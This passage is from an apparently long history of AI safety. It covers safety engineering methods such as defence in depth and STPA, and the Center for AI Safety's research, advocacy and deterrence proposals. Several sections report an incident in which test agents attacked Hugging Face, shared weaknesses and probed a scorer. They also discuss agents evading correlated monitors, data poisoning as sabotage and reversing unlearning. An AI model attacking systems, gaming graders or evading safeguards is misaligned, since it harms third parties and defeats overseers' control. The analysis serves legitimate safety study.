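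The number of nines also depends on who chooses the inputs. A program that fails on one ordinary request in 10,000 has four nines of reliability in ordinary use, but an attacker who knows how to write such a request can make it fail every time, reducing its reliability to zero.

### Layers with holes

A single safeguard is unlikely to reach many nines of reliability, so engineers combine several, an approach they call defence in depth. The psychologist James Reason pictured the safeguards as slices of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Some holes are mistakes by the people operating the system. Others are weaknesses, such as poor training or bad design, that managers and designers may have left in place for years.

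*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Thomas Woodside, applies the Swiss cheese model to AI companies. The slices, which represent layers of defense, include safety culture, anomaly detection, information security and red teaming, in which a company asks people to attack its system to find weaknesses.

Suppose a company has three safeguards, and each misses 10% of dangerous actions. If the misses are independent, the share that gets past all three is

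0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

Three safeguards that each miss 10% of dangerous actions, independently of one another, together miss 0.1%, which is three nines of reliability. But if half of each safeguard's misses have the same cause, that cause alone lets 5% of dangerous actions past all three. For example, the safeguards might all rely on the same language model, which fails to recognise a certain kind of attack. The remaining misses add only about 0.01%, so the total is about 5%, or 1.3 nines.

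A fourth safeguard based on the same language model would hardly help. One that also missed 10% of dangerous actions, but for unrelated reasons, would reduce the total miss rate to about 0.5%, or 2.3 nines of reliability. Hendrycks and colleagues recommended diverse safeguards with different weaknesses and warned of correlated failures. Diversity may be hard to achieve when a few companies' models do much of the work and much of the monitoring. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident, for example, relied on a model that had taken part in the attack.

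Other design principles limit the damage a failure causes. Under least privilege, an agent gets only the permissions its task requires, so a program that summarises email cannot delete it. Separation of duties prevents any one person or program from controlling a whole system. Loose coupling leaves enough slack between parts that a fault in one does not immediately spread to the next, which gives people time to step in. Where failure is unavoidable, a fail-safe design makes it happen in the least harmful way.

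### Accidents as an organisational problem

"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" divides the dangers into malicious use, competition between companies or countries, organisational failures, and AI systems that escape human control. The chapter on organisations draws most heavily on safety engineering. Its main claim is that a catastrophe can happen even without malicious intent or competitive pressure.

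Hendrycks and his co-authors used historical accidents to argue that disasters can happen without competitive pressure. In 1979 a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax, killing at least 66 people. In 1986 a badly prepared night shift mishandled a safety test at Chernobyl, and the Challenger space shuttle exploded about 73 seconds after launch. Challenger is an awkward example. The space race had largely ended, but Hendrycks and his co-authors themselves blame a culture at NASA that put the pace of launches ahead of safety, which suggests that an organisation can put itself under pressure without a rival.

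Their AI example comes from OpenAI, where researchers tidying up their code accidentally reversed the sign of a language model's reward. Training then favoured the answers that people had rated worst, and the model produced sexually explicit text overnight while the researchers slept. The researchers later suggested letting anyone who rated answers stop the training, as a worker can stop a Toyota assembly line. The mistake harmed nobody. It shows that a tiny error can reverse what a system learns, but it is weak evidence about whether such an error could go unnoticed in a larger project with more people watching.

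In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents of this kind are bound to happen in systems whose parts interact in ways nobody can fully foresee, especially if the parts are so tightly coupled that trouble spreads before anyone can respond. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a maintenance tag covered the lights that showed a valve's position, and the operators did not notice that the valve was closed. Perrow also warned that extra safety devices make a system more complex and can create new ways for it to fail. Adding more layers of defense to make AI safe could therefore introduce new failures.

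Perrow concluded that society should give up some technologies, including nuclear power. Hendrycks and his co-authors drew the milder conclusion that companies should concentrate on keeping accidents from growing into catastrophes. They relied on research into high-reliability organisations, which manage dangerous technology with few serious accidents. Aircraft carriers and air traffic control are the standard examples. Staff report small mistakes and near misses, study them, and prepare for surprises. Everyone is supposed to treat safety as a goal of the work and feel free to raise problems, which is roughly what engineers mean by a safety culture.

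The political scientist Scott Sagan tested the two theories against the history of American nuclear weapons in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*. He found many dangerous near misses in organisations with a reputation for excellent safety, and thought the evidence favoured Perrow. The pace of change in AI is another reason to doubt the high-reliability view. Air traffic controllers repeat similar tasks every day and can learn from small deviations, whereas an AI company may replace its most important system several times a year. Hendrycks and his co-authors conceded that the practices of high-reliability organisations are "not a panacea".

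They illustrated a weak safety culture with a claim by Bruce Blair, a former nuclear launch officer, that until 1977 the US Air Force set the unlocking codes for its missiles to eight zeros. The Air Force has denied this. They also told a story about a fictional AI company whose chief risk officer warns that a new model could help hackers. The other executives point out that nothing terrible happened last time. The officer resigns, and terrorists later use a more advanced model to steal nuclear and biological secrets.

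Their recommendations include a chief risk officer, an internal audit team that reports to the board, and a rule that a company must present positive evidence of safety before it begins training a model. They also suggest that at least 30% of a company's research scientists should work on safety, but give no calculation for the figure. Most of these measures come from industries such as finance and nuclear power, so the measures' record there is indirect evidence of their effect at an AI company.

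### Leveson's alternative

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, thinks the usual models of accidents are misleading. Her *Safety III* (2020) classed the Swiss cheese model with older models that explain an accident as a chain of failures. Such models can miss accidents in which no part fails. NASA probably lost its Mars Polar Lander in 1999 because the spacecraft's legs shook as they unfolded, and the software registered this as a landing and switched off the engines while the craft was still high above the ground. The legs and the software both worked as specified, but nobody had dealt with how they would interact.

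Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) sets out her own approach, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a control problem. A controller may be a program, pilot, manager or regulator. It gives instructions, receives feedback, and relies on a model of what it controls. Accidents happen when this control fails to keep the system within its safety constraints, often because the controller's model no longer matches reality. In the Mars example, the software's model wrongly represented the craft as having landed.

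Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is hazard analysis based on STAMP. The table shows its four steps for a program that warns doctors of sepsis in premature babies, one of three cases that Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024) examined in *From Silos to Systems*.

| Step | What the analyst does | Sepsis warning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them | A baby dies or suffers injury; the program's output is not accurate enough |
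| 2 | Draw who or what controls what, and the feedback each controller receives | Data team, developers, warning program, doctor |
| 3 | Find instructions that could be unsafe | The program raises a false alarm that influences the doctor |
| 4 | Explain how each unsafe instruction could come about and lead to a loss | The doctor does not understand the reason for the alarm and orders the wrong test |

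In the third step, the analyst asks whether each instruction could cause harm if the controller fails to give it, gives it in the wrong circumstances, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for too long or too short a time. These questions apply even when nothing has broken.

Hendrycks and Mazeika criticised the search for a single "root cause" and, citing Leveson, described safety as a property that emerges from a whole system of people and technology. "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" includes a diagram adapted from her work and an illustration of the Swiss cheese model. The *Safety Engineering* chapter of Hendrycks's 2024 textbook lists Leveson and Perrow among its sources, along with Nassim Taleb, who writes about rare and extreme events. Using several models is reasonable, but they can suggest different remedies. When a safeguard fails, a company using the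 Swiss cheese model would tend to add another, while one using Leveson's method would first ask who should have acted and what information they lacked.

The Hugging Face incident suits the second question better. OpenAI's leaders missed a warning sign that one of the company's teams had already seen. In STPA's terms, people who could have stopped the tests did not, and missing feedback is a likely reason. Another automatic detector might have produced a warning that nobody passed on either.

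### The engineers' criticism

In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argued that AI researchers confuse a system's requirements with its safety. Requirements describe what the system should do to satisfy the people who want it, while safety concerns the harm it may do to others, including while meeting its requirements. The security company Trail of Bits first published the paper in March 2023, before "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" appeared, so it is not a response to that work, although it was posted to a preprint server in June 2026.

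In Khlaaf's example, a system requirement for a self-driving car might be that it moves into the correct lane before a turn. The matching safety requirement might be that it never crosses a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user to brake, speed up or swerve at more than 2 metres per second squared. A car that met only the first requirement could reach the correct lane by cutting in front of a cyclist. For the same reason, Khlaaf classes alignment with human values as a system requirement, and thinks that even a system with good aims needs a separate analysis of what could go wrong.

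Khlaaf's distinction between alignment and safety is sound, but some alignment researchers also make it. Under Paul Christiano's definition, an aligned system can still make harmful mistakes, and Hendrycks and Mazeika treated alignment as one of four areas of safety research. Khlaaf's criticism applies more clearly to a company that cites a model's polite or compliant responses as proof that its product is safe.

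Khlaaf also objected to some techniques that AI researchers borrow. Failure modes and effects analysis, which lists each part of a machine and the ways it can fail, relies on measured rates of random failure, such as the roughly known rate at which a pump wears out. But software usually fails because of its design, and will fail again whenever the same conditions arise. This weakens the case for describing a model by its nines of reliability, since the figure holds only when each kind of input is about as common as it was in testing.

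Khlaaf proposed borrowing the concept of an operational design domain from self-driving cars. The domain is the set of conditions in which a system is supposed to work, such as certain roads, speeds and weather. Analysts can then look for hazards within those conditions and for ways the system might leave them. A general chatbot has no such limits, which Khlaaf thinks makes a full assessment of its risks practically impossible. Assessing one use, such as summarising hospital notes, is more manageable.

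Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology, one of the two researchers who had checked "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" against real deployments, made a broader criticism in *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). He applied seven of Leveson's lessons to AI, beginning with the claim that high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety. He named the 2016 paper as an example of research that concentrates on technical components and gives too little attention to how people use them. In predictive policing, for instance, researchers can remove a bias from a model's output, but officers may still make more arrests in neighbourhoods they already watch closely, and those arrests become data for the next model.

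Dobbe's most serious case is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which officials wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. The tax authority used a program to classify families by risk. He analysed the program as a controller that acted on people without any model of what a false accusation would do to them. Many families fell into debt and some lost their homes. A more accurate program would have accused fewer innocent families, but they would still have needed a fair way to challenge the decision.

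In January 2025, 96 experts published the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI. Dobbe (2025), in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, replied that the report mostly mistook the reliability of models for safety. A face recognition system can be extremely accurate and still help a government persecute people. Weather forecasts are often wrong, yet flying is safe because pilots receive new measurements and train for sudden changes. Dobbe credited the report with recognising the need for system safety, though this point is missing from its summary.

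Dobbe went on to call "safe general-purpose AI" an oxymoron. Leveson has long warned of a "curse of flexibility" in software, which has no physical limits to stop designers from making it too complicated to understand. Dobbe sees large language models as the extreme case of this curse and thinks simpler systems would be better for many safety-critical tasks.

His criticism fits the 2016 paper better than the work of Hendrycks and Mazeika, who discussed safety culture, management and commercial pressure at length. But they adopted Leveson's view more fully than they applied it. Their most detailed example is anomaly detection, a technical component, which they suggested could also reduce alarm fatigue and make inspections cheaper. They did not draw the control structure of an actual company or ask who would respond to the alarms.

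Dobbe's remedy is also incomplete. A hospital that chooses a simple program over a chatbot avoids one set of hazards, but its choice does not affect what an AI company does with a more capable model in its laboratory. For example, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any customer was using them for that purpose.

### Doing the analysis properly

Rismani and colleagues tested whether STPA works for AI. Besides the sepsis warning, they studied a reinforcement learning system for insulin doses and the use of image generators to plan videos. For eight months, they met monthly with two reinforcement learning researchers, one of whom had worked on the insulin system. For the image generators, they interviewed eight people and held a workshop with 15.

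They found that the four steps of STPA carried over with some changes. The list of losses had to include harms to privacy and creativity as well as injury. The control diagrams had to allow for changing roles. For example, a warning program that advises a doctor becomes closer to a controller if the hospital requires the doctor to follow it. Problems often came from missing feedback between the people who had collected a dataset and those who later trained a model on it. They also identified a danger that earlier uses of STPA rarely considered, which is that existing safeguards may no longer fit after a model is retrained or people use it for new purposes.

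The study shows that trained analysts can produce a sensible list of hazards for these systems. It did not compare STPA with another method on the same cases or follow the systems afterwards to see whether using the list prevented harm.

Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, noted that the safety frameworks published by the companies building the most capable models mentioned workshops, internal discussions and expert forecasts, but described no systematic way to identify hazards. Mylius applied STPA to a published plan for supervising an AI agent that its developer does not trust, and found possible human, organisational and technical causes of failure that the plan had not spelled out. The plan was only a sketch and was not presented as complete, so this is modest evidence that STPA finds what experts would otherwise miss.

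To companies that might object that STPA is slow and expensive, Mylius replied that they can start with the worst losses and reuse much of the analysis when a product changes. He cited a pilot at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on the reliability of an online service. They found defects and judged that catching them early would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. This is encouraging, though the judgment was made in hindsight and the incidents were failures of an ordinary service. Mylius does not claim that only STPA could find such problems.

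He also suggested that language models could do part of the analysis, because STPA divides a large question into many small ones. The language model tool is then another system to analyse. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) describes an AI tool for hazard analysis and the results of applying STPA to it. The hazards included unlogged calls to the language model, rules that change between runs, and reports sent out with known errors. An attacker could also alter the description of a system so that the tool overlooks a danger. Each hazard led to a new safety constraint for the tool.

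### Accidents that have never happened

Engineers learned much of what they know about aircraft from crashes, but nobody can learn about human extinction that way. According to *System safety engineering* (2014), an essay on Leveson's book, she had a similar worry about less extreme cases and rejected this "fly-fix-fly" approach for systems such as nuclear weapons and reactors, where even one accident could be unacceptable. Safety engineering therefore already includes analyzing hazards before an accident, and STPA does not need statistics on past failures.

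A claim about nines does need them. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, the highest failure rate q that remains plausible at the usual 95% level is given by

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05, so q ≈ 3/n

Supporting a claim of three nines (99.9% reliability) takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, and supporting six nines takes about three million. The tests must also resemble real use, so they can't provide this evidence for a catastrophe that might occur only when a system gains far more power than anyone would allow in a test. Hendrycks and Mazeika's nines are useful for explaining why small improvements matter, but nobody can currently say how many nines an advanced AI system has.

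Theory can sometimes take the place of trials. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, a physicist on the Manhattan Project worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. His colleagues could check this by calculating nuclear reactions and heat, and they kept checking until the day of the test. "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" treats the episode as a warning that scientists sometimes accept a small chance of extinction. By contrast, AI researchers have no theory of neural networks that lets them calculate what a new model will try to do.

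Safety engineering has less experience with systems that may act against their operators. Khlaaf distinguishes safety, which protects the world from a system, from security, which protects a system from attackers. An agent that works against the company running it creates both problems. Hendrycks and Mazeika would call such an agent a threat, which they define as a hazard with the intent to exploit a vulnerability. This intent changes the risk calculation because a capable agent, unlike a pump, might wait to act until the alarm is off. Its attempts to get past several safeguards are also not independent, and copies of the same agent can tell one another about weaknesses they find, as the agents in the Hugging Face incident did on their message board.

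STPA can still help, because analysts can list everything an agent is able to do without knowing its motives. If they find a path between two agents that are supposed to be isolated, they can close it without knowing whether an agent would use it to cheat, to cooperate on a task or to cause harm. But the list may be incomplete, and a system more capable than its analysts is likely to find some of what they missed.

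Limits that exist only as instructions are even weaker. OpenAI's instructions before the Hugging Face attack amounted to a narrow operational design domain, and hundreds of agents went beyond it. Least privilege, which gives an agent only the access its task requires, depends less on the agent's cooperation. An agent without a password cannot simply log in, though it may try to steal one.

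## The Center for AI Safety from research to advocacy

Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang founded the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) in San Francisco in 2022, a year after Hendrycks and his co-authors published "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety". Besides doing its own research, CAIS tried to get more people working on the problems described in that paper, an activity known as field-building.

One of its first projects was an online ML Safety course, which students took in summer 2022 through the ML Safety Scholars programme. According to *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective*, nearly all the graduates said they were interested in ML safety in particular. People who finish a course tend to like its subject, and the organisers thought the real test would be what the graduates did later. They also asked students for their views on existential risk.

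In December 2022 Hendrycks, Nicholas Carlini, Victoria Krakovna and others held an ML Safety workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference. The workshop offered $100,000 in prizes, half for papers that explained how their research could reduce catastrophic or existential risk. Later prizes had less to do with extinction. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Field Building* describes SafeBench, a competition for new safety benchmarks with five prizes of $20,000 and three of $50,000.

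CAIS also gave academics free use of a computing cluster, because few university laboratories can afford to run the largest models. By November 2023, about 200 people had used it for 63 projects and written 32 papers. In a user survey reported in *AISN #28*, CAIS's review of 2023, 70% of the laboratories that replied said they could not have done their project at its current scale without the cluster. The same review describes a seven-month fellowship in which a dozen philosophers wrote 21 papers on subjects such as power-seeking AI and the moral status of AI agents.

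In April 2025 the Center for AI Safety's *Compute Cluster* page listed 256 A100 processors and referred applicants to the 2021 agenda for suitable topics. By November 2026 the center listed only 80. The A100 dates from 2020, so the reduction may reflect ageing hardware more than a loss of interest in academic research.

### One sentence about extinction

On 30 May 2023, CAIS published a 22-word statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", comparing the danger to pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 people had signed it, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the best-known researchers in machine learning, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. David Krueger, co-author of the 2020 report on human existential safety, had suggested a single sentence that a broad coalition could sign.

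CAIS kept the statement short and named no remedy so that people who disagreed about what to do could still sign it. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute had published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, and many people who shared its worries disagreed with that remedy. CAIS wrote on its page for the *Statement on AI Risk* that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that the statement was meant to create "common knowledge" of how many experts took them seriously. A researcher who is privately worried may keep quiet if she thinks her colleagues would laugh. A public list of signatories helps more than private reassurance from each colleague, because it also shows the colleagues that others share their concern. Hendrycks told the New York Times that the statement was a "coming-out" for some industry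 leaders.

A signature does not show how likely the signatory thinks extinction is, or even that they think AI could cause it. The security expert Bruce Schneier signed and soon afterwards wrote that he did not think AI posed a risk of human extinction. He had focused on the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war and overlooked the first half of the statement. A survey of signatories' probability estimates would have been more informative, though it would have attracted less attention.

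Other critics objected to the emphasis on extinction. Seth Lazar, Jeremy Howard and Arvind Narayanan argued that the greatest dangers of a technology usually come from the people who control it, and that fear of runaway machines could justify giving a few companies more control. Many researchers who study discrimination and surveillance thought the statement would distract from harms that were already happening. It also looked odd that the heads of AI companies warned of extinction while continuing to build AI.

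Hendrycks replied that societies can manage several risks at once, and that ignoring present harms would be as reckless as considering only them. In June 2023 CAIS published a short paper supporting measures that would help with both present and future harms, including legal liability for harm caused by AI and human oversight of automated decisions. The reply is reasonable but incomplete, because a legislature has limited time. The first major bill that CAIS's lobbying arm sponsored dealt only with extreme harms.

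### The California bill

American charities may spend only a limited part of their money on lobbying. In 2023 CAIS's leaders set up a separate organisation, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which could lobby more. In *Leading AI Companies Join White House's Voluntary Commitment to Enhance AI Safety*, CAIS itself strongly supported the promises that seven companies made to the White House in July 2023 and hoped that binding ones would follow.

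In February 2024 California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill on the safety of very large models. The Action Fund was one of its three official sponsors, which in California help draft a bill and campaign for it. The final bill applied to models whose training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. A developer would have had to write a safety plan before training, be able to shut the model down completely, and hire an outside auditor each year. The state could have sued a company whose model contributed to a "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

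Several of these duties resemble the safety-engineering practices in "An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks", which Hendrycks co-wrote the year before. Hinton, Bengio and Elon Musk supported the bill, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got some of them, then wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Opponents pointed out that Hendrycks had co-founded Gray Swan AI, a company that tests AI systems and might have gained business from mandatory audits. He gave up his stake in July 2024.

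The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He objected that it selected models by size and cost without considering whether they were used for dangerous work or important decisions. Smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, he wrote, so the bill could give people a false sense of security.

Heidy Khlaaf and Roel Dobbe had similarly argued that a system's setting matters. But a rule limited to particular uses might not cover internal tests, such as the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face in 2026. In 2025, Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents.

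### Tests of dangerous knowledge

CAIS's researchers kept publishing throughout these campaigns. In *Representation Engineering* (October 2023), Andy Zou and colleagues looked for directions in a language model's internal activity that correspond to ideas such as honesty. They gave a model contrasting prompts, for instance to answer honestly and to answer dishonestly, recorded its activity for each, and calculated the direction v along which the two sets differed most. Measuring activity along v gives a probe. Adding some of v to the activity h changes the model's behaviour:

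h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. In the MASK benchmark, which separates lying from being mistaken, such an intervention made models somewhat more honest under pressure.

WMDP (March 2024) tests knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Its first version had 4,157 multiple-choice questions. The questions cover material close to the dangerous knowledge, so that publishing them doesn't give the knowledge away. The researchers also used the benchmark to test unlearning, which means removing knowledge from a trained model. In the revised version of their method, training minimises

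‖h(x) − c·u‖² + α‖h(x′) − h₀(x′)‖²

Here x is hazardous text, x′ is ordinary text, h is the activity of the model in training and h₀ is that of the original model. The first term pushes the model's activity on hazardous text towards a random direction u, scaled by a constant c, which disrupts its processing of that text. The second term keeps its activity on ordinary text close to the original model's. The method lowered a small model's score on the biology questions from about 64% to 31%, where guessing would give 25%, and lowered its score on a test of general knowledge by about one percentage point.

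Later that year, Jakub Łucki and colleagues showed that most of the knowledge was still there. Retraining such a model on as few as ten unrelated examples could bring it back, which matters most for openly released models.

The Virology Capabilities Test (April 2025), which CAIS built with the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, consists of questions about practical problems in virus experiments, often with a picture. Virologists with internet access averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's o3 model scored 44%. The result undermined the assumption that language models cannot acquire practical laboratory knowledge. It does not show that a novice with a chatbot could make a virus, because answering questions about an experiment is easier than doing one.

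WMDP and the virology test are mainly about misuse, which Amodei and colleagues excluded from their 2016 definition of an accident. *CheatBench* (September 2026) returns to one of the 2016 problems. It gives agents difficult assignments in ten categories, with opportunities to find hidden answers, copy another agent's work or interfere with the grading, and checks the agents' actions for attempts to cheat.

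### An exam for general ability

*Humanity's Last Exam* is harder to reconcile with CAIS's principles. CAIS and the data company Scale AI collected 2,500 questions from specialists in more than 100 subjects, keeping questions only if leading models got them wrong, so the low scores at its release in January 2025 were partly a result of the selection. The research group FutureHouse estimated that 29% of the chemistry and biology answers conflicted with published evidence, and the exam's own team put the share at about 18% after a review.

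On its research page, *CAIS AI Safety Research*, CAIS says it avoids research that makes models safer only by making them generally more capable. The exam does not break this rule, because it does not train models and CAIS labels it a capability benchmark. This label also avoids the problem that "Safetywashing" describes, in which a test of ability is presented as a test of safety. A public measure of progress can also help governments prepare.

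But the stricter worry about capabilities externalities is that safety researchers bring powerful systems closer, and a famous exam gives companies a target. In July 2025 Musk's company xAI made its results on *Humanity's Last Exam* a centrepiece of its Grok 4 launch. The exam probably had little effect on the pace of AI, because companies already had plenty of benchmarks and strong commercial reasons to improve. It is still an awkward project for an organisation that asks others to consider such side effects. CAIS released two more tests of general ability in 2025, one made up of difficult puzzles and the other of real freelance jobs. The best agent at the time completed only 2.5% of the jobs to an acceptable standard.

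### Deterrence by sabotage

In March 2025 Hendrycks published *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI. They wrote for national security officials and treated superintelligence as a military problem between states. They proposed deterring rivals, keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists, and strengthening a country's economy and armed forces.

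In the deterrence argument, a state with the only superintelligence could dominate all the others, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. Rivals would fear both outcomes, so they would have reason to sabotage the project. They might begin by spying, then covertly interfere with training, openly attack power supplies and, in the extreme case, bomb data centres. A government that expected this would see little point in racing. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called the situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They suggested keeping data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and making clear in advance which projects would provoke one.

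A simple calculation shows how much the argument asks of sabotage. Let G be what a government expects to gain if its project succeeds, L what it loses if a rival wrecks the project, and p the chance that a rival does so. Racing looks unattractive only if

pL > (1 − p)G, or p > G/(G + L)

If the government values superintelligence at nine times the loss, p must exceed 90%. Sabotage has to be more reliable as the value of superintelligence rises, and that value is supposed to be enormous.

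Critics, including three researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, doubted that states could be so reliable. Software can cross a dangerous threshold without any visible sign, whereas a missile launch is easy to recognise. Developers might also spread a project over many sites. A threat to bomb another nuclear power's data centres might not be believable, and carrying it out could start the war it was meant to prevent.

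Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answered later in 2025 in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argued that a rival need not know the exact moment of danger, because projects of this size need vast data centres and thousands of employees, and information leaks. They also compared deterrence with its alternatives, an open race or a treaty that someone would have to enforce. Sabotage can also be repeated, and four independent attempts with a 50% chance each would give a 94% chance of at least one success. But all the attempts will fail if the rival is looking in the wrong place, and a successful one may only cause a delay. The reply makes deterrence more plausible for very large projects, but it is weaker if algorithms improve until a much smaller project is enough.

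In May 2026 CAIS proposed a second kind of deterrent. Its *AI Safety Newsletter* explains that rivals could secretly turn a developer's AI systems against it, for example by placing poisoned text online for the developer to collect as training data. Leaders who feared such sabotage might hesitate to give AI control of weapons or of further AI research. The proposal depends on developers having no reliable defence. Earlier work by Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika treated hidden functions in a model as a hazard that researchers should learn to detect, and better detection would weaken this deterrent.

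### Calling for a slowdown

The Center for AI Safety's newsletter became more insistent in 2026. In August, after the attack on Hugging Face, *AISN #78* said that more models might escape unless somebody deliberately slowed AI development, because computer security improves more slowly than AI. It also said that the agents had been trying to steal answers, but the outside investigation published three weeks later found that most of them were trying to learn how the scorer worked.

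In September, the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* addressed the objection that China would overtake the United States during a slowdown. It argued that Chinese companies would slow down too, since they often train their models to imitate American ones. This is a good answer to the fear that China would keep advancing at its present speed, but companies that copy the leader could still close the gap while the leader waited.

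On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, CAIS published the MisAnthropic Statement. It read "Anthropic is not a safe AI company", according to The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026). CAIS charged that Anthropic was racing to be the first to build AI systems able to improve themselves, even though the company itself warns that such systems could escape human control. At least 80 prominent people had signed by then. Six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) put the number at more than 1,000 in *AISN #86*.

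The signatories had little else in common. Exame's *'A Anthropic não é uma empresa de IA segura'* (2026) lists the psychologist Steven Pinker and two Nobel laureates alongside Guillaume Verdon, who campaigns for faster AI development. It also notes that the letter accuses the company over its conduct and involved no technical test of its models. Three years earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed CAIS's one-sentence statement about extinction.

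Part of the accusation rests on a public change in February, when Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development on its own if its safeguards were inadequate. The usual defence is that a company that stops alone falls behind less careful rivals and makes the world no safer. CAIS had answered this at the time in a newsletter issue headed *Also, Anthropic Removes a Core Safety Commitment*, arguing that when one company loosens its commitments, others speed up, which becomes a reason to loosen them further. Both arguments can be true, and together they support rules that bind every company.

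According to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*, CAIS also alleged that Anthropic had tried to weaken proposed laws in California and New York. The company's record on SB 1047 partly fits the allegation, since it sought a narrower bill before speaking in favour of the bill. Anthropic had not replied when The National published its article. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes the company as losing allies that had helped make it.

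Hendrycks's own advisory roles at AI companies complicate the criticism. He became a safety adviser to Anthropic's competitor xAI when Musk launched it in 2023, and later also advised Scale AI. ChinaTalk's *Superintelligence Strategy with Dan Hendrycks* introduced him as an adviser to both companies in 2025. He took a one-dollar salary from each company and no shares in xAI, so he had little to gain financially.

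However, a conflict of interest can arise without money. When xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report, Sam Marks of Anthropic called the launch reckless. Hendrycks replied that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but the company had not published the results. An adviser may achieve more in private than a critic can in public, but outsiders cannot check whether Hendrycks did. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin was among those who signed the statement against Anthropic.

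### Before and after May 2023

The history so far suggests that CAIS turned from research to advocacy. The 47 papers listed on its research page, including many that Hendrycks wrote before CAIS existed, allow a rough test of this. The table divides the papers at the date of the extinction statement, using the page's own dates and labels.

| Kind of paper | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 8 | 8 |
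| Anomaly detection | 3 | 0 |
| Machine ethics | 4 | 3 |
| Tests of general ability | 0 | 3 |
| Other technical work | 1 | 8 |
| Conceptual work | 2 | 7 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

Two of the papers in the last column first appeared earlier, in 2019 and 2022, but moving them would not change the overall pattern. Technical work continued, making up 22 of the 29 later papers. The busiest year was 2025, with eight. Only three had appeared in 2026 by the end of September, which may be the start of a decline or just year-to-year variation.

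The subjects of CAIS's research changed more than the amount of it. CAIS has listed no paper on anomaly detection since 2019, and most of its later robustness papers deal with attempts to misuse language models, whereas the early ones dealt with damaged or unusual photographs. Language models would probably have drawn these researchers away from photographs even if CAIS had never published a statement.

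CAIS's finances are a poorer guide because the Action Fund keeps separate accounts, so CAIS's own tax filings would understate any move towards lobbying. The early donations do show what kind of organisation the donors thought they were funding. Open Philanthropy gave CAIS about $5.2 million in general support in 2022 and another $4 million in 2023, and classified both grants as work on risks from advanced AI. Companies belonging to the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX gave CAIS $6.5 million in 2022, according to FTX's bankruptcy administrators. FTX's charitable fund also focused on humanity's long-term future.

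The timing supports the view that advocacy followed from what the founders already believed. Hendrycks had admitted in 2022 that he kept most of his worry about extinction out of the 2021 agenda, and the workshop prizes for papers on existential risk came five months before the statement. Public interest in AI grew quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. By 2023, a young organisation could get a hearing in Washington for a worry that might have driven away its academic audience in 2021.

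The case that CAIS changed its mission rests on its activities. Someone who cares only about ordinary accidents would find its course on robustness and its computing cluster for academics useful, but would have little use for a deterrence strategy for superintelligence or a campaign against one company's share sale. By June 2026 CAIS's home page, *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI*, listed research, field-building and advocacy for safety standards as its mission. Its summer fellowship that year was for scholars in economics, law, international relations and related fields.

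The founders' fear of extinction therefore explains why CAIS took up advocacy, but the later work did not continue the ML Safety programme. "Unsolved Problems in ML Safety" included forecasting tools for political leaders under systemic safety, but it called on researchers only to build the tools, leaving others to tell the leaders what to do.

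## Attempts to define and measure the field

Researchers have tried to settle what AI safety is by arguing for a definition and by counting papers. Counting also depends on a definition, though it looks more objective, because researchers must first decide which papers are about safety. For accident research, the most important decision is how to classify work on robustness, distribution shift and anomaly detection.

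### Any harm from AI

Harding and Kirk-Giannini defend a very wide definition, which they call the Safety Conception. Under this definition, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development or use of AI systems. It covers discrimination, invasions of privacy and environmental harm from training, as well as extinction.

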